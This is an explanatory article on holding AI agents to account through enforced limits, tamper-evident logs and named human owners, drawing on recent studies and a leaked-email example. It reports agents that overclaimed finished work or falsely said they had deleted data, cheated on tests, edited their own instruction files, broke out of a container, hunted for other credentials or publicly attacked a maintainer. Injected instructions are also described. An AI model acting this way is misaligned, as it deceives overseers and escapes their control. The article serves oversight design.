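# Limits, records and named owners: three ways to hold AI agents to account

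## What does it mean to hold an AI agent to account?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and acts on the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, change bookings and search files, often for long stretches without anyone checking each step. Holding an agent to account means making sure that, when it does something it should not have done, people can find out what happened and somebody has to answer for it. Organisations mainly do this by limiting what the agent can do, recording what it did and naming an owner, a person who answers for it. Other safeguards include testing an agent before release and training the underlying model to refuse bad requests, but limits, records and owners are the main ones available once the agent is in use.

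### Agents and the people around them

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer surrounds it with code that passes some of that text to other programs, such as a browser, a command line or an email account. Each action the agent takes through these programs is a tool call. The result goes back to the model as more text, the model picks the next action, and the loop runs until the task ends or something stops it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the surrounding code and its tools "scaffolding"; Shi and DiFranzo (2026) use the word "harness" in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. This layer determines what information the model receives, which tools it can call and what evidence is kept, so dependable limits and records have to be built there rather than in the model.

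*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that the chatbot wrote. An agent can run the code itself, so there may be no such person, who would have been the most obvious one to question afterwards.

Several organisations may be involved in building and running one agent. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it into use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts that draws its definitions from American and Australian government standards, counts a company as a deployer whether it uses the system internally or offers it to the public. A bank that licenses a customer-service agent is therefore a deployer, and the laboratory that trained the model and the firm that assembled the agent are both developers.

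*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the duties between developers and deployers. Developers should tie an agent's permissions to its current task and build the checks that run before a tool call. Deployers should fit those permissions to their own setting and decide which actions need fresh authorisation. Developers should also build the logging, which deployers should configure and protect. When an agent runs on machines outside the developer's control, as freely downloadable agents do, part of the responsibility moves to the deployer.

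### The actor and the forum

Much of the writing on accountable agents uses a definition from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted a way to tell whether the institutions of the European Union answer to anyone, and defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever can demand the explanation, such as a manager, a regulator, a court or a customer with a complaint.

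For Bovens, the consequences need only be possible, and they can be as informal as a ruined reputation. That possibility separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. Openness alone is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. A company could let customers download every log its agent produced without yet having answered to anybody.

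The first difficulty is that an agent can take an action but often cannot answer for it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition and concludes that people too often cannot question today's AI, discuss its answers with it or sanction it. Sanctions are the hardest part. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, combined a literature review with 27 interviews of AI professionals and argue that software lacks capacities that accountability presupposes. Nobody can sue it, imprison it or make it feel remorse, and they do not expect better engineering to change that. One interviewee, a professor of computer science, compared AI to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the dog's owner. A company can retrain an agent or switch it off, but that is closer to repairing a machine than to penalising anyone, and an injured customer gets nothing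 from it.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) leaves open whether software agents could themselves take part in accountability relationships. It asks what it would mean for an agent to give accounts, demand them from others and improve through the exchange. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not identify anyone a court could summon.

So the actor has to be a person or an organisation, and the difficulty is deciding which. Bovens describes the same problem in large bureaucracies, where a policy passes through so many hands that outsiders cannot tell whose it was. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for their own contribution. An agent's "many hands" include the developer, the deployer, the employee who set the task and whoever granted the permissions. Sometimes none of them looks like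 a fair target, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Sometimes nobody can find the people involved. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, published a personal attack on a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib after the project rejected the agent's code. According to Nguyen and colleagues, its operator stayed unidentified for over a week, which left a forum with no one to question during that time.

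### One leaked email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case, lightly adapted here, that illustrates the three mechanisms. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it to a customer on behalf of an employee. The next day the customer reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

A limit would have blocked the email or stopped the agent from opening records it didn't need. A record of the agent's actions would have let the company find out which records it opened, what it sent and whether anyone approved the message. An owner would have had to explain to the customer, and perhaps to a regulator, why the agent could read those records and email information from them.

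| Mechanism | When the organisation sets it up | When it does its main work | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Before the agent acts | During the run, at the moment of the tool call | A barrier |
| Record | Before the run, with entries added during it | After the action, when someone reads it | Evidence |
| Owner | Before the agent starts work | After something goes wrong, and at each review of the agent's permissions | Someone who answers |

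People can learn different things about an agent before launch, during a run and afterwards. Before launch, as Nian and colleagues point out, people can inspect code and settings but not behaviour. In the email case, a scan then could have flagged that the email tool kept no structured log. During the run, software can intercept the message and check it against a policy. Afterwards, an investigator has only the evidence that was captured and has survived, which is one reason Nian and colleagues think no single mechanism is enough.

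### Instructions, self-reports and approvals

Each mechanism has a weaker substitute that resembles it. For limits, the substitute is an instruction. Software outside the model applies an enforced limit. For example, an email tool can reject any message that contains another customer's account number, whatever text the model produces. A stated limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never disclose one customer's data to another", and the model may or may not follow it. In *A Sign on a Climbable Wall*, the developer Shimo4228 describes starting with a written rule against opening certain logs, because posts by strangers could have planted hidden instructions in them, and then writing a script that intercepts and blocks the tool call. Shimo4228 concedes that workarounds remain even with the script, but rates it far above the rule.

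Outsiders can also get a model to ignore its instructions. *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025, in which attackers tried to slip in new instructions. Given ten attempts, the attackers succeeded about half the time. Some agents can change their instructions themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had working email accounts and command-line access. The agents could edit the text files that held their operating instructions, and a rule in such a file restrains an agent only as long as the agent leaves it there.

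An agent's own account of its work can be mistaken for a record of it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models feasible file-review tasks, without instructing them to lie or sabotaging their tools, and compared each final report with the transcript of tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as touched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap in its report. The second figure is less certain than the first because a language model judged the wording of the reports, while the first came directly from the transcripts.

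Shapira and colleagues saw something similar, with more at stake, when an agent reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. The company in the email case therefore learns little by asking its agent whether it checked what the customer was allowed to see. The company needs log entries that the surrounding software wrote at the time of the call.

An approver, who accepts or rejects a single action before it happens, is also easily mistaken for an owner, who answers for the agent's purpose, permissions, conduct and eventual retirement. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) illustrates its framework with an email agent whose settings send the draft for approval to the "initiator", meaning whoever started the task. An employee in that role might read the draft carefully and still not know why the agent can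 open every customer's file, because someone else granted that permission.

Naming an owner can be an empty gesture. Nguyen and colleagues describe arrangements in which a person is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for every AI identity to have a designated human owner who is accountable "in substance, not merely form".

### Are limits accountability at all?

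On a strict definition, limits are not a form of accountability, because accountability means answering for what has happened and limits are meant to prevent it from happening. Bovens strongly supports this objection. He distinguishes accountability in the narrow sense, which looks back at conduct, from the wider category of control, which also includes orders, rules and incentives that direct conduct beforehand. A filter that blocks an email is therefore a form of control but not of accountability, since nobody has to explain anything when it works.

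In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) sort current thinking about agent accountability into four conceptions, based on continuous observation, public reputation, prevention and attribution. Attribution here means a reliable path from a harmful action to a definite legal person, open only through due legal process. They argue that only attribution carries legal force. Prevention cannot replace it, because some harmful actions will get past any barrier and someone will then have to trace them. They admit that the person identified may be a front for whoever is really responsible. Their preference for attribution suits their own work, since the paper describes a national identity system for agents in China that they helped to build, but their point about prevention holds regardless of that interest.

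Someone at the company chose the agent's limits, either by deciding that the email agent could read the whole customer database and send messages without review, or by accepting those settings as they came. That decision is conduct, so a forum can ask for the reasons, find them poor and attach consequences. Bovens also leaves room for questions before the event. Parliamentary committees sometimes make ministers justify their position before they travel to Brussels, and officials adjust their policies because they anticipate a bad verdict later. A team that has to defend an agent's permissions before launch is in much the same position.

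This makes limits something people account for, but a barrier is not itself an account, so the objection holds under the narrow definition. But that definition also excludes records and named owners. Shi and DiFranzo say logs may be evidence within an accountability procedure without being the procedure. Cheng and colleagues use "accountability" largely for traceable decision records, which in Bovens's terms are material for a hearing that still has to take place. An owner whom nobody questions has not given an account either. If records and owners count as accountability mechanisms because a forum can use them, limits do too. The customer would also have preferred a limit that stopped the email from being sent.

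### What the three compete for

Limits, records and named owners do different jobs, but in practice they compete for the same people and budgets, so work on permission checks can leave less time for logs. *Right to History* (2026) argues that academia and industry "have built the policy layer but not the evidence layer". It says that many systems set bounds or grant permissions, but that the ones it reviews keep no lasting record of actions that an outsider could verify. The paper proposes a system to fill this gap, so its assessment may be biased towards finding one.

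Shi and DiFranzo found a somewhat different shortage in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 were clear about how tool calls are handled and 37 about traces of activity, but only 6 made clear where a person or policy could step in, and only 2 how to recover from a wrong action. The two findings are compatible if most of those traces are working logs for engineers rather than evidence fit for a dispute. Neither finding shows what companies do privately, and Shi and DiFranzo picked documents rich in technical detail, which are probably better than average.

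Holding an agent to account conflicts more sharply with speed than with cost. Agents are valuable largely because nobody has to watch each step, and having a person approve every tool call removes much of that value. Shi and DiFranzo add that constant approval requests produce habit and fatigue, until consent becomes superficial. Automatic checks take much less time. Nian and colleagues tested their own tool and found that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. The tool also wrote a signed log entry in the same step, so one system can supply both a limit and a record. But somebody still has to read the entries, and an owner with forty agents has less attention for each than an owner with two.

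Lawmakers also have to choose what to emphasize. They can require barriers, demand records or make a particular person liable, and companies will tend to spend money on whatever the law penalizes. If a rule required only logs, the company in the email case could keep excellent ones and continue sending customers the wrong data. If it required only a responsible person, the company could appoint someone with no logs to read and no authority to switch the agent off.

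## How do limits set in advance work, and what do they miss?

An enforced limit acts after a model proposes a tool call and before another program carries it out. In the email case, the model has by then written a request that names the email tool, the recipient and the text, but nothing has left the company. Software can still refuse the request at that point, and whether it does depends on what somebody decided beforehand about recipients, records and amounts.

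### One tool call at a checkpoint

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a checkpoint that runs on a separate machine from the agent. Applied to the email, it would work like this:

1. The agent's program sends the proposed call to the checkpoint, with a reference to the employee's latest message, which carries a cryptographic signature.
2. The checkpoint works out from the signature whose authority the call rests on. A sentence in a web page that claims to come from a manager has no signature, so it confers no authority.
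3. The checkpoint compares the call with a policy that the agent can neither read nor edit. The policy covers who may use the email tool, whom they may write to and how often. If the policy does not mention a tool, the answer is no.
4. The checkpoint logs its decision and returns a yes or a no.
5. After a yes, it can supply the key that the email service requires, so the agent's own machine never has to store one.

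Aegis, the tool that Nian and colleagues tested, can also hold a call until a person decides. Holding makes most sense for irreversible actions. The design in *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) suspends blockchain transactions above a fee allowance, and any email to an outside address, until someone approves them.

The policy has to cover the details of a call as well as the name of the tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service should run. With most numbers it is routine maintenance, but with zero it shuts the service down.

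A checkpoint also has to be the only route to the actions it controls. Kodathala tried the gateway with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools for files, web access and commands. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. *AEGIS* (2026), which is unrelated to Nian and colleagues' tool of the same name, has a similar gap. The 2026 system rejects requests above a resource threshold, but it does not apply its policy to requests to tools it has not catalogued.

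### Narrowing what an agent can reach

Other limits reduce what any call can do, whoever asked for it. Narrow credentials are the clearest example. If the email agent's credential opens only the record of the customer the agent is serving, even a persuasive instruction won't get another customer's data out of the database.

Separating test systems from live ones works in much the same way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the log includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a production database. The company says agents sometimes mistake a shared resource for a test one. If test credentials do not work on the live system, that mistake results in an error message.

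Network isolation restricts where an agent can send data and what it can fetch. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built a strict version for coding agents. All traffic went through a proxy that the agent could not reconfigure, which allowed only a fixed list of 205 domains and the addresses the agent's own software needed. Most of the file system was read-only, and the agent ran without administrator rights. The operating system applied these restrictions to every program the agent started, so launching another program gave it no extra access.

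Caps on spending and on the number of calls limit the damage a series of bad actions can do, though they do not stop the first one. Brokers' pre-trade controls apply the same idea to trading algorithms. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also recommends giving agents a "propose" version of each tool that makes changes. The agent drafts the change, and a separate process applies it and keeps a history so that someone can reverse it.

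### A perfect score on 48 attacks

Nian and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks they had chosen themselves, including planted instructions, unauthorised tool use and attempts to send data out. Aegis blocked all 48 before they had any effect, but it also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a comparable checkpoint, so delay is a weak objection to checking every call.

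The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of everything the tool might face, a checkpoint that missed 6% of attacks would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping them all. The sample was not random, because the people who built the tool also picked the attacks. A fixed set gives attackers no chance to study the defence and adapt, and it contains only kinds of attack that somebody has already thought of. It also cannot show how Aegis would handle a well-meaning agent that oversteps while trying to finish its task. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is their own and that the test was small.

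The false alarm rate could also be higher in ordinary work, because the harmless calls tested were things like database queries and file reads, which may be easier to judge. Even at 1.2%, an agent that made 200 calls in a run would be wrongly stopped two or three times on average.

Kodathala's test has the same weakness, since the researcher who built the gateway also adapted its eight attack scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*. But it compared agents with and without the gateway. On their own, the fully evaluated models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive of the fifteen models refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any of them, so safety on these attacks no longer depended on which model the company had bought.

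### Attempts and openings

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a simple way to separate what the agent does from what its surroundings allow. Call an action out of scope if the deployer did not authorise it, whatever the reason for it. Let *a* be the chance that the agent attempts such an action at a given step, and *b* the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. The chance of an out-of-scope effect at that step is then

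e = a × b.

If the email agent tries to open a forbidden record on 2% of its steps (*a*), and its permissions let half of those attempts through (*b*), *e* is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. Training and instructions mostly change *a*. Isolation, permissions and careful handling of credentials mostly change *b*, which is the part a deployer can usually control.

Small chances add up when an agent keeps trying. In Bouke's worked case, an agent has up to 10 attempts. Each has a 0.01 chance of an out-of-scope effect and a 0.01 chance of legitimate completion, and either one ends the run. Write *h* for the chance that an attempt ends the run, here 0.02, and *K* for the number of attempts. The cumulative risk is

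(e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the run ends within 10 attempts, which is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.183. The fraction *e/h* is the share of endings that are bad, which is one half here. Their product is about 0.0915, which Bouke prints as 0.092.

Suppose the deployer halves *b* by tightening permissions. The chance of an out-of-scope effect falls to 0.005 per attempt, *h* falls to 0.015, and the cumulative risk falls to about 0.047. That is slightly more than half the original figure, because some runs that would have ended badly now continue to further attempts. Halving *a* would have the same effect in the formula.

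The formula also shows why impossible tasks are dangerous. If the agent can never finish legitimately and never stops, a bad ending becomes certain with unlimited attempts. Capping the number of attempts helps, and so does giving the agent a way to give up. In the original example, adding a 5% chance per attempt of stopping safely would cut the ten-attempt risk only from 0.0915 to about 0.074, but it would cut the long-run risk from one half to one seventh.

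The calculation assumes that the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, but they may change. An agent that meets a barrier may look for another route, so changing *b* can also change *a*. Bouke therefore does not treat the two as separate causes.

There are also no good estimates of either number for agents in real use. Bouke examined 22 incident reports and found that the environment had let an out-of-scope effect through in 20 of them. These reports can't show how often limits fail, because people mostly write them when something has got through and rarely count the attempts that an enforced limit blocked. Of 102 safety evaluations that Bouke also examined, only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, even partly. In one of those, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. In another, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt and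 only 3 included an effect. Counting only completed violations would have badly underestimated how often the models attempted them.

### How well instructions hold

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of limit almost directly. The researchers gave five models simulated office and technical tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or migrating a dataset. There was no attacker, and the agent could always finish by permitted means. The main experiment varied whether the agent's working text still contained the rules and whether the simulated system made a forbidden action possible. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary of progress, which can easily leave out the rules.

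| Share of runs with an unauthorised effect | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules still in the agent's text | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55% |

Each cell covers 300 runs. The zeros on the left are true by design, since an agent cannot do what the system does not offer. They held whether or not the model still had its instructions, which is the practical advantage of an enforced limit. On the right, the limit was only stated, and agents broke it in roughly one run in eleven even when the rules were intact.

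The instructions worked better in ten other kinds of task, all run under time or performance pressure. There, 62% of runs ended in a violation when the rules were missing, and none did when Ying and colleagues restored them. In four of those kinds of task, they also tested summaries that kept the rules. None of these runs ended in a violation, compared with 87% when the summary omitted the rules. One agent's summary kept the goal of repairing a live service but left out the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval, so the agent went ahead without it.

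Ying and colleagues conclude that software should preserve an agent's restrictions whenever it shortens the history. This takes little effort and is clearly worth doing, though the 9.33% is a reason not to rely on it alone. The experimenters removed the rules on purpose, so the study cannot show how often working agents lose them, but it does happen. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 28 of them, the agent had lost an instruction in this way, and in 38 it had ignored one.

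Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent could then pass only by cheating. On a set of short programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. On larger projects with many files, stricter wording reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%.

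Enforced limits were more dependable here but had drawbacks. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved legitimate performance, though some agents cheated in other ways.

The researchers then let agents flag an error in the task for a human, which ended the run. On the larger projects, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI's o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These are 2025 models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the size of the drop suggests that agents often misbehave because they have no acceptable way to fail. Bouke points out that the totals don't show how the option reduced cheating. Agents may have stopped before they would have cheated, or the option may have changed their whole approach.

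### When the checkpoint is a person

Flags and approval requests only help if the human pays attention to them. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People seem to judge a whole plan more critically than a single command in the middle of a job.

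Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

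Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated checker the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in a practice environment, and people may take more care with their own code. The fall in attention might also partly reflect the kind of tester who gets through 50 requests in a session. But even if the testers' success rate were doubled to allow for all this, they would still miss almost three-quarters of the dangerous commands.

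Many people stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 cases that Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, more attention would not have helped much because the request contained too little information, often showing a command but not what it would do to the files.

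The automated checker is an enforced limit because the agent cannot skip it, but its verdicts come from a model and are less predictable than a fixed rule. Anthropic's earlier post reported that the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, such as by treating a request to tidy up as consent to something drastic. Anthropic says the checker may be worse than manual review for someone who carefully reviews every action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

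The evidence favours asking people for approval rarely, about plans and irreversible actions, and describing the consequences in terms they can judge. An approver who sees one outgoing email, with the names of the customers whose data it contains, has a reasonable chance of spotting a problem, but is much less likely to spot it in the sixtieth request of the afternoon.

### Harm within the rules

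Limits most obviously miss harmful actions that the agent has permission to take. Kodathala says aiAuthZ cannot prevent two such cases: a destructive action by a user who is entitled to take it, and a series of permitted calls that together produce a bad result. The leaked email could easily belong to the second group. The agent is allowed to read customer records and write to customers. The harm comes from putting one customer's record into another customer's message, which a policy that checks each call separately might not detect.

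Stronger isolation does not solve this. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) distinguishes the mechanism that enforces a boundary from the policy that sets what lies inside it. If the policy gives the agent access to the wrong thing, a stronger mechanism leaves that access in place. The mechanism can also fail, as it did when OpenAI agents broke out of a container during the Hugging Face incident, and no policy can make up for that.

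People also have to foresee a hazard before they can write a rule against it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues found that command filters often failed because they matched particular wording, and unlisted wording could produce the same effect. Rules about effects, such as which files may change, cover more unexpected cases. But someone still has to know in advance which files matter, and that depends on the task.

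Overly broad credentials let a small mistake do more damage. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control over the account. The automated checker caught the mismatch. In another case, an agent hit a login error and began looking for other credentials. Bouke's table of 22 incidents lists an exposed or shared credential in eight and open network access in 19. Broad access is common partly because it saves effort. To keep a credential narrow, someone has to work out what the task requires and update the credential when the task changes.

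### The work that limits prevent

Every limit also stops some legitimate work. In a simulated banking test, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven attacker-directed calls the agents made, but it also blocked a genuine payment to a first-time recipient. A bank might accept that trade-off, though a business that pays new suppliers every day might not.

Davidovich and colleagues measured this drawback most thoroughly. They tested twelve combinations of model and agent software on 89 coding tasks, first with no restrictions and then under the strict network, file and administrator limits described above. Under the limits, all twelve solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. A company that chose a model on its unrestricted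 score could therefore get worse results or a higher bill than it expected.

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the limits forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. A third of the trials with usable evidence (675 of 2,051) included at least one blocked action. Early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs. The extra failures came mostly from agents that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. In the two tasks the researchers examined most closely, much of the extra cost came from agents rebuilding tools they could no longer download.

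Part of that waste may be avoidable, because the agents were not told about the restrictions and discovered them only through error messages. Telling agents about enforced limits might prevent some failed attempts, although the experiment did not test this. Davidovich and colleagues did find that the losses were predictable. They were concentrated in 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the limits, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. A deployer can therefore check for likely losses by running a known solution under the proposed limits before paying to run an agent. The experiment measured only the limits' harm to performance, so it cannot show whether they were worth it.

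Overly strict limits can also make people less safe by driving them to switch protection off. In one report that Zhong, Liao and colleagues analysed, a user disabled protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Their alternative, a file system called YoloFS, lets the agent work freely but keeps its changes provisional until the user accepts or discards them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Provisional changes cannot protect a secret once someone has read it, so YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

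## What can a record of an agent's actions prove, and who reads it?

The leaked email got past the limits because the agent had permission for every step. When the customer complains the next day, the company has to rely on what its software recorded when the email was sent. A good record can establish a lot about that email, but only if somebody reads it. A company with many agents produces far more entries than its staff can read.

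### What an investigator has to establish

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an audit should deliver and work back to the evidence it needs. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* whether it complied with a stated policy, *r* who or what was responsible, and *σ* how well protected the evidence is. If any of the five is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

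The investigator first needs a usable description of the action. An entry that reads "email tool called, 14:03" proves that the agent sent something, but without the recipient and the text nobody can reconstruct the leak. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many of the relevant actions appear in the log and how many of the necessary fields it keeps for each. A log can include every relevant action and still lack nearly all of the necessary fields.

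Context can change what the same action means. Suppose the agent first drafted a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent reworded it and an employee approved the new version. A log that contains only the final message shows no sign of a problem. If the log also includes the blocked draft, the agent may appear to have worked around a rule. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools rarely represent retries, fallbacks and handovers as distinct stages.

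To say whether the email broke policy, the investigator needs a written rule and the facts the rule depends on. Assigning responsibility also requires a record of the whole delegation chain, from the employee through the agent and any add-on it used to the email service. Even Aegis, which records every call it checks, captures only the immediate caller and the session. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) suggests that the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep their own records and pass along a shared identifier, so that an investigator can join the records later. The paper also proposes recording each change in the agent's permissions, because an agent may gain or lose authority partway through a task. For the email, those entries could show when the agent gained access to the customer database.

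The last condition is that nobody could have altered the evidence without being detected. Nian and colleagues grade this from 0 to 3. Grade 0 is an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit. At grade 1, entries can only be added. At grade 2, a chain of mathematical fingerprints also links the entries, and at grade 3 they carry digital signatures as well. The other four conditions depend on this one, since a detailed log is of little use if someone may have altered it.

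The five conditions make a good checklist, but Nian and colleagues have not yet used them to audit a working system from start to finish. They also do not say how high a system should score on each measure, and they expect the required score to vary with the risks and the applicable rules.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues also prove a result about rules that software can check. Each rule needs certain fields, and if one of them is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the answer is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". They say the result is not deep, but it is a problem for anyone who has already built a log without the fields a rule needs.

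Take a log that stores the tool, the time and the recipient of each email:

| Rule for the email agent | What the record must contain | Can this log decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Send no more than 50 emails an hour | Tool and time | Yes |
| Write only to addresses on the customer list | Recipient, and the list as it stood that day | Yes, if the company kept the list |
| Get an employee's approval before sending | Approval and its time | No |
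| Never send one customer's data to another | Text of the email, and whose data it contains | No |

Recording more entries of the same kind does not help. After a million emails, the company still could not show that an employee had approved any of them. If it added an approval field tomorrow, it could check approval for future emails but not for those already sent.

Even if the record includes this field, leaving it empty is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody approved the email, or that somebody did and the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues treat the general problem as unsolved and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each stage. For the email, the software could write "approval requested" and then "approved", "refused" or "no answer", so that a missing entry would be a warning.

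The practical lesson is to write the rules first and then design the log around them. That works for approvals and spending caps, but less well for a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", because someone has to judge what counts as identifying. Nian and colleagues leave rules of that kind for future research, although the email case may well depend on one.

### Three entries in a chain

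Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a standard log format that shows how tamper-evident records work. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it:

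prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1)))).

Reading from the inside out, JCS puts the previous entry into a standard form so that every program sees identical text, SHA-256 computes the fingerprint, and hex writes it as 64 characters. Here is a log of the leaked email, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

| Entry | What it records | Stored fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint anyone can compute from this entry |
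|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, agent opens customer A's record | none | 7c1e… |
| 2 | 14:02:31, agent opens customer B's record | 7c1e… | b940… |
| 3 | 14:03:05, agent emails customer A | b940… | 2fd8… |

Suppose an employee edits entry 2 to show customer A's record. Entry 2's fingerprint is no longer b940…, but entry 3 still contains b940…, so a check fails at entry 3.

A determined forger would recalculate the fingerprint and change entry 3 to match. The last entry is even easier to forge, because no later entry contains its fingerprint. A chain on its own therefore stops only people who cannot rewrite every entry after the change.

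Signatures make the forgery harder. The software that writes the log computes a fingerprint of each new entry and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. To alter entry 2, the forger now needs the private key as well. Someone inside the company may have it, so Sharif also recommends storing a fingerprint of the whole chain in a separate system at the end of each session. If the company later rebuilds the log, its fingerprint will not match the stored one. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose registering important records with a public-style log that issues a receipt. The receipt proves that a record existed in that form at a certain time. They treat the record's authenticity as a separate matter, which evidence about the system that produced it can support.

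*Right to History* arranges the fingerprints in a tree instead of a line. Each fingerprint at the bottom represents an entry, and each one higher up combines two below it. To show that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the company supplies one fingerprint for each level of the tree. Fourteen levels are enough, because 2^14 is 16,384. At 32 bytes each, the 14 fingerprints make up the 448-byte proof that the paper reports. A regulator who already holds the top fingerprint can check the entry about the leaked email without seeing entries about anyone else.

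### What an intact chain leaves open

An intact chain is evidence that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them, but it doesn't prove that the entries were true or that the software recorded everything that happened. A log kept at Kodathala's gateway, for example, would have had no entries for actions that agents took with their own built-in tools, yet its chain would have passed every check.

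*Right to History* guarantees a complete record only of actions that pass through its own recorder. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker with full control of the machine, who could stop the recorder, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. The owner of a personal computer has this control, and so do some of a company's administrators, who may be the people an investigator wants to question.

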